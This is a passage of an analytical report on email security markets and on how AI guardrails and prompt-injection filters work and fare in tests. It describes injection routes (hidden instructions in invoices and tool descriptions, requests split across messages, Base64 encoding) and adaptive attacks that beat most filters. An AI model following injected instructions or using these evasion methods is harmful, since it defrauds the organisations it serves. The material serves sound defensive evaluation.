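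Google later said that its users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If the two figures cover the same period, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion. Valimail, which sells DMARC services and so has a commercial interest in these results, also counted 2.5 million domains publishing new authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024.

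Enforcement followed in stages. Microsoft applied similar rules to its consumer addresses, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, in May 2025 and chose to reject mail that failed them. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email delivery, 37% of senders were unfamiliar with the rules, though many of these may have been too small for the rules to apply. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, found in 2025 that about 48% of 1.8 million leading domains had a DMARC record, up from about 27% two years earlier. Fewer than 8% of the domains had a policy of "reject".

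So the forged invoice would still get past the sender checks for most suppliers. Unauthenticated mail fell by 65%, but harmful mail may have fallen less, because spammers can authenticate their own domains. The rules mainly help by tying each bulk sender to a domain, so that Gmail can judge the domain on its record and block it with less risk to genuine mail. The senders paid for this, not Gmail's users, and many hired companies like Valimail to help, so the rules created a market for outside products.

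Large services can also act against the people who supply attackers. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. By June, messages linked to it had fallen from an average of 15.1 million a month to 1.2 million. Microsoft detected 2.4 billion phishing emails that June, so Tycoon2FA had never been more than a small part of the problem, but the disruption helped people on every mail service.

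### The macro default, 1990s to 2022

Companies use Office macros, which are small programs inside documents, to automate paperwork. Criminals used them to install malware, usually by emailing a document and persuading the recipient to let the macro run. Macro viruses date from 1995, but Microsoft did not block macros in files from the internet by default until 2022. Throughout that period, other companies sold filters that scanned attachments. The 2022 change is therefore a useful test of what happens when a platform maker changes a default that other companies have long sold protection against.

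The security industry asked for the change. Ducklin (2022), writing for the antivirus company Sophos in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, recalls that Sophos urged Microsoft for years to let people remove macros or install Office without them. Microsoft refused because users and reviewers judge software by what it does out of the box, and Office without macros might have looked inferior to its rivals. Microsoft did make it harder for macros to copy themselves between files and added a warning before they ran. Criminals responded by putting instructions for enabling the macro in the document, often with an arrow pointing to the button.

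In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a way to block macros in files from the internet altogether. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros, based on data from Advanced Threat Protection, a filter Microsoft sold as an extra. The block was off by default. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, administrators can set such policies only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not the edition for smaller businesses. Those businesses are also the least likely to have a specialist on staff.

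Microsoft announced the new default in February 2022. Windows attaches a tag called the Mark of the Web to files that come from the internet, and Office now refuses to run macros in a tagged file unless the file is in a trusted location, carries a trusted signature or meets one of a few other exceptions. Users can still remove the tag, but they have to find a checkbox in the file's properties. Before, they could run the macros by clicking a button at the top of the document. Microsoft withdrew the change in July after customers complained, then restored it within weeks, as The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* recounts. The change began reaching most subscribers on July 27 and reached the slowest business update channel in January 2023.

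The best-known measurement comes from Proofpoint, a large gateway vendor. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. That period ended a month before the main release of the new block, when only people testing preview versions had it, although Microsoft had also begun to disable an older kind of Excel macro. Proofpoint's explanation, that attackers moved early in response to the announcements, is plausible. However, a few large criminal groups have a big effect on such counts, and one of them caused a spike in March 2022.

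Later figures are more convincing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns using the main type of macro in 2021 and nearly as many using the older Excel type, but by 2023 macros barely appeared in its data. Proofpoint competes with Microsoft for email security customers and had no commercial reason to make Microsoft look good. IBM found that spam carrying documents with the main type of macro fell 93% from 2022 to 2023.

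Attackers quickly changed their methods. Many put their files inside ISO or RAR containers, because Windows tagged the container but not the document inside it. Over nine months, the use of macros fell by two thirds, while campaigns with containers or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. The use of shortcut files rose by 1,675%, from a very low start. Early in 2023 attackers moved on to OneNote, a note-taking program whose files can hold scripts. Microsoft responded by extending the tag to files inside ISO containers in November 2022 and blocking dangerous attachments in OneNote the following spring.

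None of these sources counts successful infections before and after the change, so the net benefit is uncertain. There is still good reason to think it was positive. ISO and shortcut files existed long before 2022, but criminals mostly chose macros, presumably because they worked better or cost less. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes attackers who kept experimenting after the change, with no single reliable technique to replace macros. By the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft classed only 4–6% of malicious attachments and similar payloads as conventional malware. Nearly all the rest tried to steal passwords, a shift also due in large part to companies moving their files and mail online.

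The sale of filters may have delayed the change. Microsoft had a working fix from 2016, a policy setting, but left it off by default for six years while selling a filter that caught the same attacks. This is the kind of evidence that would support the substitution hypothesis. The most influential customers probably had a filter, the policy or both, and some of them depended on macros. But Microsoft's reason for refusing in earlier years was competition over features, and the complaints in July 2022 show that the compatibility problem was real, as it was with the Windows XP firewall. Filters may have made it easier for Microsoft to wait, but the outside vendors argued against the default even though they profited from it.

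### Mail that goes around the filter

A gateway protects its buyer only if all mail passes through it. The hotel's MX record directs ordinary senders to the gateway, but the hotel's mail service also has its own public address. If the service accepts mail from anyone, the criminal can send the forged invoice directly to that address. For Exchange Online, the address is easy to guess because Microsoft builds it from the customer's domain name.

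Rao and colleagues tested how many customers had closed this route. They studied 673 university and college domains and 928 popular .com domains that used one of 15 filtering services in front of Google, Microsoft or Zoho, a smaller mail provider. They began delivering a message to each domain from a computer unconnected with the filter and checked whether the mail service refused it. Of the 1,577 configurations they could assess, 1,262 (80%) let mail bypass the filter. The rate was 88% for Gmail and 78% for Exchange Online.

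Some vendors' instructions were partly to blame. Mimecast's Gmail guide left out the step of restricting incoming mail, and 95% of its Gmail customers were exposed. Proofpoint's guide explained the risk, but 87% of its Gmail customers were still exposed, so better instructions would solve only part of the problem. Rao and colleagues also found administrators who avoided the restriction for fear of losing genuine mail, and some who had apparently listed Gmail's own servers as a backup in case the filter failed.

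The study slightly overstates the danger, because mail that bypasses the gateway still passes through the mail service's own filter, which gives these customers roughly the baseline protection. A few may also have blocked direct mail by a method that the test couldn't detect. But the study may understate the danger for customers who relaxed the built-in filter because they had a gateway, since they would be less protected than customers who never bought one. The researchers measured exposure, not attacks, but attackers do use this route. In 2025 the security company Varonis described a campaign that delivered forged internal messages to more than 70 organisations by sending them straight to Microsoft's servers.

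Nobody has both the ability and a strong reason to fix this. The filter company can't control what the mail service accepts, and the mail service's own restriction works only if the customer switches it on. When Rao and colleagues reported their findings, Proofpoint, Forcepoint and Hornetsecurity said they would notify customers or share better instructions, while five vendors, including Barracuda and Cisco, called the matter out of scope because it concerned the customer's settings. Google and Microsoft could presumably detect that a customer's MX record points to a filter and offer to close the other route, which would help customers of every filter company.

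### Microsoft's comparisons with its competitors

Since July 2025 Microsoft has published quarterly comparisons of Defender for Office 365, its paid email filter, with other companies' products. The comparisons use real mail in volumes no independent laboratory can match. But Microsoft sells one of the products being compared, chooses the definitions and holds the data. SE Labs reviewed the method at Microsoft's request and praised its use of real threats.

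The gateway comparison counts serious threats missed per 1,000 users. Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender missed 59% fewer than the best gateway from February to April 2026, and that it also came first in the three earlier rounds. However, the definition of a miss has changed. In the first round, Microsoft gave gateways, but not Defender, credit for threats they removed shortly after delivery. The latest round counts any threat that a gateway didn't detect before delivery as a miss. The figures also cover different companies, and those that pay for a gateway on top of Microsoft's service may be larger or more heavily attacked, which would make any gateway look worse.

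The second comparison covers products that connect to the mailbox through Microsoft's programming interface and move messages after Defender has finished with them. The industry calls this integrated cloud email security. Microsoft expresses what these products catch as an addition to its own catch:

| Type of mail | Average gain, first report (July 2025) | Average gain, February–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
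| Malicious | 0.30% | 0.13% |
| Spam | 0.51% | 0.28% |
| Promotions and bulk mail | 20% | 16.85% |

On these figures, the products mostly reduce inbox clutter, but even a small gain in catching malicious messages can matter. If Defender catches 100,000 a year at a company, a 0.13% gain would catch another 130, and a single diverted payroll could cost more than the product.

Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* objects that Microsoft counts only messages that a product moves after delivery. Check Point's product stops most threats before delivery, so those threats aren't counted. The criticism seems fair, since Microsoft's description of its method confirms that a "catch" is a moved message. Check Point prefers a December 2025 ranking by the analyst firm Gartner, which put Check Point first of 14 vendors for core email protection and Microsoft joint eighth. Gartner's scores reflect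 analysts' assessments and don't measure how much each product catches, so they can't settle the dispute.

Microsoft also says that, of the threats removed after reaching the inbox, Defender removed 96% in the latest quarter, up from 45% when Microsoft first published the figure. The figure excludes threats that nobody recognised, so it doesn't show that 96% of harmful mail leaves the inbox.

The comparisons provide little evidence about the baseline, because Defender for Office 365 is an add-on to the basic filter in every mailbox. Their one effect on the baseline has been in handling promotional mail, where Microsoft found that outside products helped most. Microsoft responded by building a Promotions folder into Outlook, which it plans to turn on by default once the folder is generally available. Filtering promotional mail matters less for security than anything else the outside products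 do.

### Logs for customers who paid more

In 2023 hackers working for the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials in Exchange Online. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. An email gateway could not block this attack, because the hackers got in without sending a message.

The State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023, through an alert its staff had set up on logs that record when someone opens items in a mailbox, and told Microsoft. Microsoft supplied those logs only with its more expensive subscriptions. PC Gamer's *US gov report slams Microsoft over email hack* reports that, according to an official review, the department could detect the attack only because it had paid for a higher tier. Other customers with the same intruder in their mailboxes but a cheaper plan had no such logs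 to check.

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11. On July 19, after pressure from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, Microsoft promised to include the logs in its standard plans at no extra charge. The rollout took many months, but the speed of the decision suggests that most customers had lacked the logs because of their price, not because of technical limits. Storing logs does cost money, but the case still resembles Dupuit's example of railways that left third-class carriages without roofs so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it.

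The review appeared in April 2024. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The logs wouldn't have prevented the theft of the key, but they would have let more victims discover the intrusion. The baseline stayed low because Microsoft sold the logs as an extra, and it rose when a powerful customer was attacked and the price list became a public embarrassment.

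### Why companies still buy gateways

The market for paid email filtering has survived free filtering. In 2021, fourteen years after Google bought Postini, the investment firm Thoma Bravo paid $12.3 billion for Proofpoint. Rao and colleagues found that 15–17% of the domains they surveyed used one of the 15 filtering services.

Part of the demand comes from features other than catching attacks, such as detailed reports and finer control over what employees may send and receive. A second filter also has some value because it differs from the first. A criminal can open a Microsoft account, send test messages to it and reword them until they arrive. To defeat a second company's filter as well, the criminal has to repeat the work without knowing which filter the victim uses. Catching a few more of the attacks that remain, like the forged invoice, can save a lot of money.

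Microsoft now treats these companies as partners as well as rivals. It runs a partner programme for outside filters and has announced that Proofpoint's newer product, which connects through the programming interface, is joining it. Gateways are less effective against attacks that don't arrive by email. Traffic on Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, typically doesn't pass through a gateway, and by the end of June 2026 attackers were making nearly ten times as many malicious calls through Teams each week as in mid-2025.

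## How AI firewalls and guardrails work

Suppose the hotel that received the forged linen invoice now has an AI agent in its accounts department. A clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoice from the linen supplier and report back. The agent looks up the hotel's payment rules, searches the inbox, reads the invoice, calls the bank's payment tool and writes a reply. A guardrail can check text or actions at each step. As of November 20, 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 such products. Twelve were commercial or cloud services, and five were open source or had an open-source edition.

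The model can only write text. To make a payment, for example, it writes a tool call, which names the payment tool and fills in values such as an account number and an amount. An ordinary program around the model then carries out the call. Guardrails depend on that program, because it can send any text or tool call to a filter before passing it on.

### One payment, from request to reply

The clerk's message is the first thing to check. If the hotel uses Check Point AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, its software sends the message to the vendor, which either flags it or doesn't. According to Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, the filter can look for attempts to override the agent's instructions, harmful content, personal data, malicious links and anything the customer adds. The hotel's software then decides whether to block the message. But if someone has stolen the clerk's password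 and asks for a payment to a new account, the wording can be identical to an honest request, and the filter can't tell them apart.

Some filters also check messages without the rest of the conversation. Google's Model Armor checks each prompt separately, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, so a user could split a forbidden request across several messages that each look harmless. Check Point's product accepts earlier messages as context, but it treats the developer's instructions as trusted and doesn't check them, including any outside text the developer pastes into them.

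Next, the agent retrieves the hotel's payment rules from a store of company documents. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes a separate check in NeMo Guardrails, the company's open-source toolkit, that filters the retrieved passages before the model receives them. For documents that rarely change, Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* recommends checking them once, when the customer adds them. This saves time and money, but the customer has to repeat the check after every edit. A filter may catch a passage that tells the model to ignore its instructions, but if somebody has changed the hotel's payment limit from 5,000 to 50,000, nothing in the wording is suspicious.

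An AI assistant's inbox search might return an invoice from a criminal, with hidden text that tells AI assistants to pay a different account. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which a small filter scores every tool result, and the program replaces a flagged result with a notice that it omitted the data. The model then receives neither the hidden text nor the rest of the email, so if the filter flags a genuine invoice by mistake, the supplier doesn't get paid.

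The criminal could also leave out the hidden text and print new bank details on the invoice. A prompt-injection filter would find nothing, because the invoice contains no instruction to an AI system. The agent may still pay the criminal, just as a person might.

The payment call is the best place to stop both versions, because it has to contain the criminal's account number. The hotel can allow payments only to accounts on an approved list, and nothing written in an email can override that rule. But the rule doesn't check whether the hotel owes the money, so it would allow both payments if a duplicate invoice led the agent to pay the real supplier twice.

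Check Point can also compare a tool call with the conversation. It flags a call that could leak data, gain extra access or destroy something, if nothing the user or developer wrote justifies it. In Lakera's example, a customer asks about an order and the agent tries to send customer records to an outside address. This check would probably let the hotel's payment through, because the clerk asked for a payment and sending it to the wrong account isn't among the listed dangers.

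The program can also pause and ask a person to approve a sensitive action, as OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes. An employee can then phone the supplier to confirm the new account. However, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that relying heavily on human approval sacrifices the agent's autonomy and can lead to "approval fatigue".

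Finally, a filter can check the agent's reply. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails either replaces the reply with a fixed message or masks the sensitive parts, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. A filter can recognise a bank account number, but it can't tell from the text alone whether the reader is the clerk, who may be entitled to see it, or a hotel guest, who is not. Checking the reply also happens too late to stop the payment.

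### Checks that the customer has to connect

A customer can buy a product that covers all these steps and still leave some of them unchecked. Check Point's filters, for example, run only where the customer's policy assigns them. Many companies also install a guardrail as an AI firewall, in a gateway that carries all their traffic to AI models, so they don't have to change each application. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* documents a plug-in that connects one such gateway to Lakera's filter. The plug-in checks only prompts by default. It can also check replies, but it never sends the values in tool calls to the filter, so nothing would check the payment if the hotel relied on this plug-in alone.

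Microsoft offers checks on tool calls and tool results in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, but only as a preview. A guardrail on a Foundry agent replaces the one on the underlying model, so a developer who adds a lenient guardrail to an agent can end up with less protection than if they had added none.

Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions. The model reads a description of each tool it can use, and outside companies write many of them. In Lakera's example, the description of a weather tool contains an instruction for the model to read a file of passwords and include the contents in its request. Check Point's product can screen these descriptions, and customers can exempt a legitimate tool that it flags by mistake. The exemption depends only on the tool's name and main description, so if the supplier later hides an instruction in another field, such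 as the explanation of a parameter, the filter skips it.

### Patterns, classifiers, judges and policy checks

The simplest filters look for fixed words or formats. AWS includes word filters in Bedrock Guardrails, and Check Point lets customers write their own patterns. Like a virus signature, a pattern finds only what somebody has already described. Patterns are easier to evade than signatures, because anyone can reword or translate an instruction, but a virus author has to change a program without breaking it. Patterns are therefore better at finding things with a fixed form, such as card numbers in a reply, than at finding attacks.

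Small classifiers learn from examples. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a free model, trained on a large collection of known attacks, that labels text "benign" or "malicious". The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects have. The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 2,000 characters, so software has to split longer documents.

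Prompt Guard works much like a spam filter, which also learns from past examples and gives each message a score. But a spam filter can also use the sender's reputation and the results of SPF, DKIM and DMARC, while Prompt Guard gets only the text. Its mistakes can also be more serious. People can recover a genuine message from the spam folder, but an agent that loses a tool result halfway through a task may be unable to finish.

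Like web application firewalls, AI filters can miss attacks because they process input differently from the systems they protect. For example, Model Armor doesn't decode Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, but many language models can read it. The firewall bypasses that Akhavani and colleagues found relied on similar mismatches.

A second language model can act as a judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free models that take a written policy and a text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and give a verdict. A customer can change the rules by rewriting the policy, whereas a classifier must be retrained on new examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the judge is slow and uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's own systems therefore use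 small classifiers to choose what its internal judge reads. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some launches.

None of the older products has a close equivalent to the judge. The nearest comparison is a human moderator with a rulebook. But because the judge is also a language model, the text it reviews may contain instructions aimed at it, so the attack it is checking for can also work on the judge.

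Policy checks on tool calls apply rules rather than interpret language. AWS's version, Policy in AgentCore, sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule allows. In one of AWS's examples, the rules allow a bulk discount only for top-tier customers who order at least 50 items, and never on limited editions. The same call always gets the same result. This design closely resembles a network firewall that rejects every connection except those on a list.

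The two differ in where their information comes from. In AWS's example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, but the model fills in the other values. A rule in another example forbids refunds above $500 or more than 90 days after the order. The limit on the amount is reliable because the tool pays the amount given in the call. The order date, however, is only what the model supplies. If an attacker gets the model to supply a false date, the rule accepts it unless the refund tool looks up the order itself.

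A rule that checks one tool call at a time can also miss a danger that builds up over several calls. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to post meeting summaries in a Slack channel. Posting becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such rules, lets the program include earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data in each check. The rule can then block the post if somebody has labelled the document as confidential.

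Products increasingly combine these methods. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested rules that block a request when a classifier's score for violent content exceeds 0.2. The system blocked an English death threat every time, but in one setup it blocked a Japanese threat to beat someone up only three times out of four. Jinno thinks the score probably varied around the threshold, which would explain why a fixed rule gave different results for the same request.

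### Ten thousand alerts for ninety attacks

Imagine a service that receives one million requests a day, 100 of them hostile. Its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Each day it catches 90 attacks, misses 10, and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 alerts is for a real attack. If each alert takes a minute to review, the service needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If it blocks flagged requests without review, 9,999 harmless requests fail every day.

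A filter that caught every attack would add only ten real alerts. Reducing the false positive rate makes much more difference:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Total alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | about 5,090 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | about 180 | 50% |

Lakera says its customers typically see a false positive rate below 0.5% at production scale, after the filter is adjusted to their data. The table assumes that the filter still catches 90% of attacks at each rate, but in practice a stricter alert threshold also lets more attacks through. The results also depend on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million requests were hostile, the original filter would raise 18,900 alerts, and nearly half would be real attacks.

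False alarms do more harm with AI agents, because a single alarm can stop a whole task. If a task involves 20 tool results and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the task has an 18% chance of at least one. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this effect by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 simulated tasks without an attacker. The PIGuard classifier flagged 29.5% of the harmless results and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged result only confirmed that a password had been updated.

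Other classifiers did much better, and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of the results. But a low rate on ordinary text didn't guarantee a low rate on tool results, since one of ProtectAI's classifiers flagged 0.5% of web pages and 30.1% of tool results. How the software presents the text also matters. In a second set of tasks, identifying the input as a tool result cut the false positive rate of another classifier, Sheltron, from 85.6% to 4.4%. A buyer therefore has to test a filter on the agent's own data.

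### A hundred tries at 1% each

An attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt has only a small chance of working. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance, perhaps because the filter misses 10% of attacks and the agent obeys 10% of those it misses. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

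As with web application firewalls, real attempts aren't independent, so blind repetition is less effective than calculated. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more than 1% of the time on later attempts, as the next section's tests of adaptive attacks show. Filters that score the same message differently each time, like the one Jinno tested, may let an unchanged message through on another try.

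Failed attempts also let the defender react. If the service suspends an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to just under 10%. Lakera recommends sending a user ID and network address with each request so that customers can find repeat offenders. This tracking works better against a logged-in user attempting a jailbreak than against a stranger who emails injected instructions and can easily change addresses.

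### Delay, price and access to data

Each check adds a delay, and agents need many checks. If a task has 20 tool calls and the program takes a tenth of a second to check each call and each result, the user waits four extra seconds. Agent Security Index reports that the vendor Lasso claims its newest filter takes under five milliseconds per decision, which would cut the wait to about 0.2 seconds. The delay with Lakera's product depends on the length of the text and the number of filters, but the company says it caps the total.

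Chatbots usually show an answer word by word, which makes it hard to check before the user sees it. In blocking mode, the APISIX plug-in holds back the whole answer until the check is complete. Lakera recommends checking a sentence at a time, because part of a sentence can mislead a filter. In its example, the filter flags "I like to kill" but clears the answer when the sentence continues with "time by playing video games". An application can also show text immediately and remove it if the filter flags it, but users may read it first.

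Cloud companies charge by use. Google Cloud counts the tokens in prompts and responses, so a long document costs more to check than a short question. AWS charges for each type of filter the customer turns on. If Bedrock Guardrails blocks a reply, the customer still pays for generating it, as well as for checking the prompt and the reply. Free filters such as Prompt Guard still need computers to run on and someone to maintain them. The developers of LLM Guard, another free toolkit, stopped maintaining it in July 2026, so its users will have to keep up with new attacks themselves.

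A hosted filter also gives another company access to the text it checks, and better checks tend to need more text. Lakera's comparison of tool calls with the user's request requires the conversation history, so a hotel using this check may have to send its guests' questions and suppliers' invoices to the vendor. The hotel can avoid this by running the filter on its own computers, but then it has to maintain the filter itself.

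Google says that Model Armor discards text after checking it unless the customer turns on logging. But Google also advises customers to start in a mode that records violations without blocking anything. That mode is useless without logs, which may contain parts of the text. Lakera, AWS and APISIX offer similar modes. They help customers find false alarms before blocking affects real users, but a customer who never switches to blocking only records attacks without stopping them, as many owners of web application firewalls did.

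### When the filter stops answering

A customer has to decide in advance what happens if the filter's service fails. A system that fails closed blocks everything it can't check, which keeps attackers out but also stops the customer's agents during an outage at the filter company. A system that fails open lets everything through, so the agents keep working without protection, and an attacker who can overload the filter can get past it.

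The APISIX plug-in fails closed by default if the filter hasn't answered within five seconds. But it passes any traffic it doesn't recognise as an AI request, unless the customer changes that setting. A company that has chosen to fail closed may therefore still let some traffic through unchecked.

A badly written rule can have the same effect as an outage. Jinno wrote a single rule to cover two AI models, one on Amazon's cloud and one on Microsoft's. Amazon's system accepted the rule and marked it active, but couldn't evaluate it for the Microsoft model and refused every request to that model, including harmless ones. Splitting the rule in two solved the problem. A fault like this can stop every agent that sends its requests through the same gateway, though it doesn't crash the whole computer, as CrowdStrike's driver did in 2024.

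## How well AI guardrails hold up in tests

NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI guardrails, reports that its filter for injected instructions catches 99.8% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless text. It also puts its jailbreak filter 18 percentage points ahead of Amazon's and 59 ahead of Microsoft's. Even if these figures are accurate, they cover only the attacks that NeuralTrust tried. Vendors' rankings also tend to favour whoever publishes them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) mentions an index from another vendor, Guardrails AI, in which the company's own products lead most categories.

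### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

In most tests, the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks and harmless text through the filter once and counts the misses and false alarms. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes each failed attempt and tries again. Suppose a filter stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a fixed list, a miss rate of 1%. An adaptive attacker who works out why the remaining attack succeeded can write a hundred more like it, and the filter may stop hardly any of them.

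Fixed lists have other weaknesses. Their attacks were usually written to fool an AI model, often an old one, rather than to get past a filter. Filter developers can also train on public lists. Liu, whose false-alarm measurements appear in the previous section, searched PIGuard's published training data for material from the tests used to judge it and found 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, a well-known collection of documents with injected instructions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, calendars and payments.

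Training on an attack's wording didn't help by itself. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but as short, separate prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others. A filter seems to work best on text in the same form as its training examples, so a high score may mean only that the test resembles those examples.

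Some filters still did well. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on the kind of text agents read, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and every attack in a second agent test, with almost no false alarms. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the tests, although Liu's search could detect only exact copies. Liu treats these detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks were fixed in advance.

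### Up to 800 tries against four filters

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known adaptive test. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

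Four of the 12 were filters. An automated search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
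| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The search beat three of the filters at least 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time. PIGuard also stopped the fixed attack completely, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent finished by about half. That fits Liu's finding that PIGuard's default setting flags nearly 30% of harmless tool results. Part of PIGuard's protection comes from preventing the agent from working. Prompt Guard and Model Armor let most work continue but did little to stop even the fixed attack.

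Changing the model made about as much difference as adding the best filter. Without a filter, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. PIGuard reduced that to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while Prompt Guard left it at 75%. So a filter can help protect a stronger model, but how much it helps varies widely.

More than 500 people also attacked a selection of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, but it had only one run at each scenario, while the people had many independent attempts between them.

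Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacker generous resources, because they wanted to know whether anyone could beat a defence, not how much effort it would take. The search received the filter's confidence score after each try and could fail repeatedly without being locked out. A criminal who emails an invoice to the hotel normally sees neither the score nor what the agent did. However, three of the four filters are free to download, so the criminal could practise on a private copy first. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited", because filters are easy to install and do block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

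Later work found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests, though the attacks did not always succeed as often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard and other defences around a small open model. The defences that did best against fixed attacks still let adaptive ones succeed up to 50% of the time.

The gap also exists in models without an outside filter. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded much more often. If a model already resists nearly all the attacks on a fixed list, a filter that catches the same attacks adds almost nothing.

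The same study still provides a reason to use a filter. By its measure, attackers succeeded 2.72% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but 8.19% of the time against the minor update that followed, and customers could not have predicted the increase from the version number. Much of the earlier model's advantage came from declining to answer more often. A separate filter doesn't change when the model does, so it could stop some of the additional attacks.

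### Who deserves credit for a refusal

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters that three large cloud companies supply with their AI platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products and benefits if the platforms' filters look weak. Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names, set every filter to its strictest level and finished testing before March 10, 2025. The test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from a public list, all of which had worked before.

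| Platform | Jailbreaks that the input filter missed | Harmless prompts that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 123 (47%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 11 of 123 (9%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 9 of 123 (7%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were for maths questions. Regardless of Palo Alto's interests, these results suggest that the strictest setting behaves very differently from one platform to another. The comparison left out Palo Alto's own products, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

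The filters on the models' answers caught two harmful responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. In many cases the model had already refused, so the filters had nothing to catch. A customer who sees only the refusal might credit the filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines this attribution problem. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the defence appeared to have a significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text it received during scoring. A stronger attack would not have revealed the error. Buyers therefore need to see results for the same agent with and without the filter, as in the AgentDojo table above.

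### Newer tests of products on sale

Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Lakera Guard (now Check Point AI Guardrails) caught 95.6% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged only 0.3%. A buyer relying on this comparison alone would choose PIGuard, but Liu's AgentDojo results alone would lead them to avoid it.

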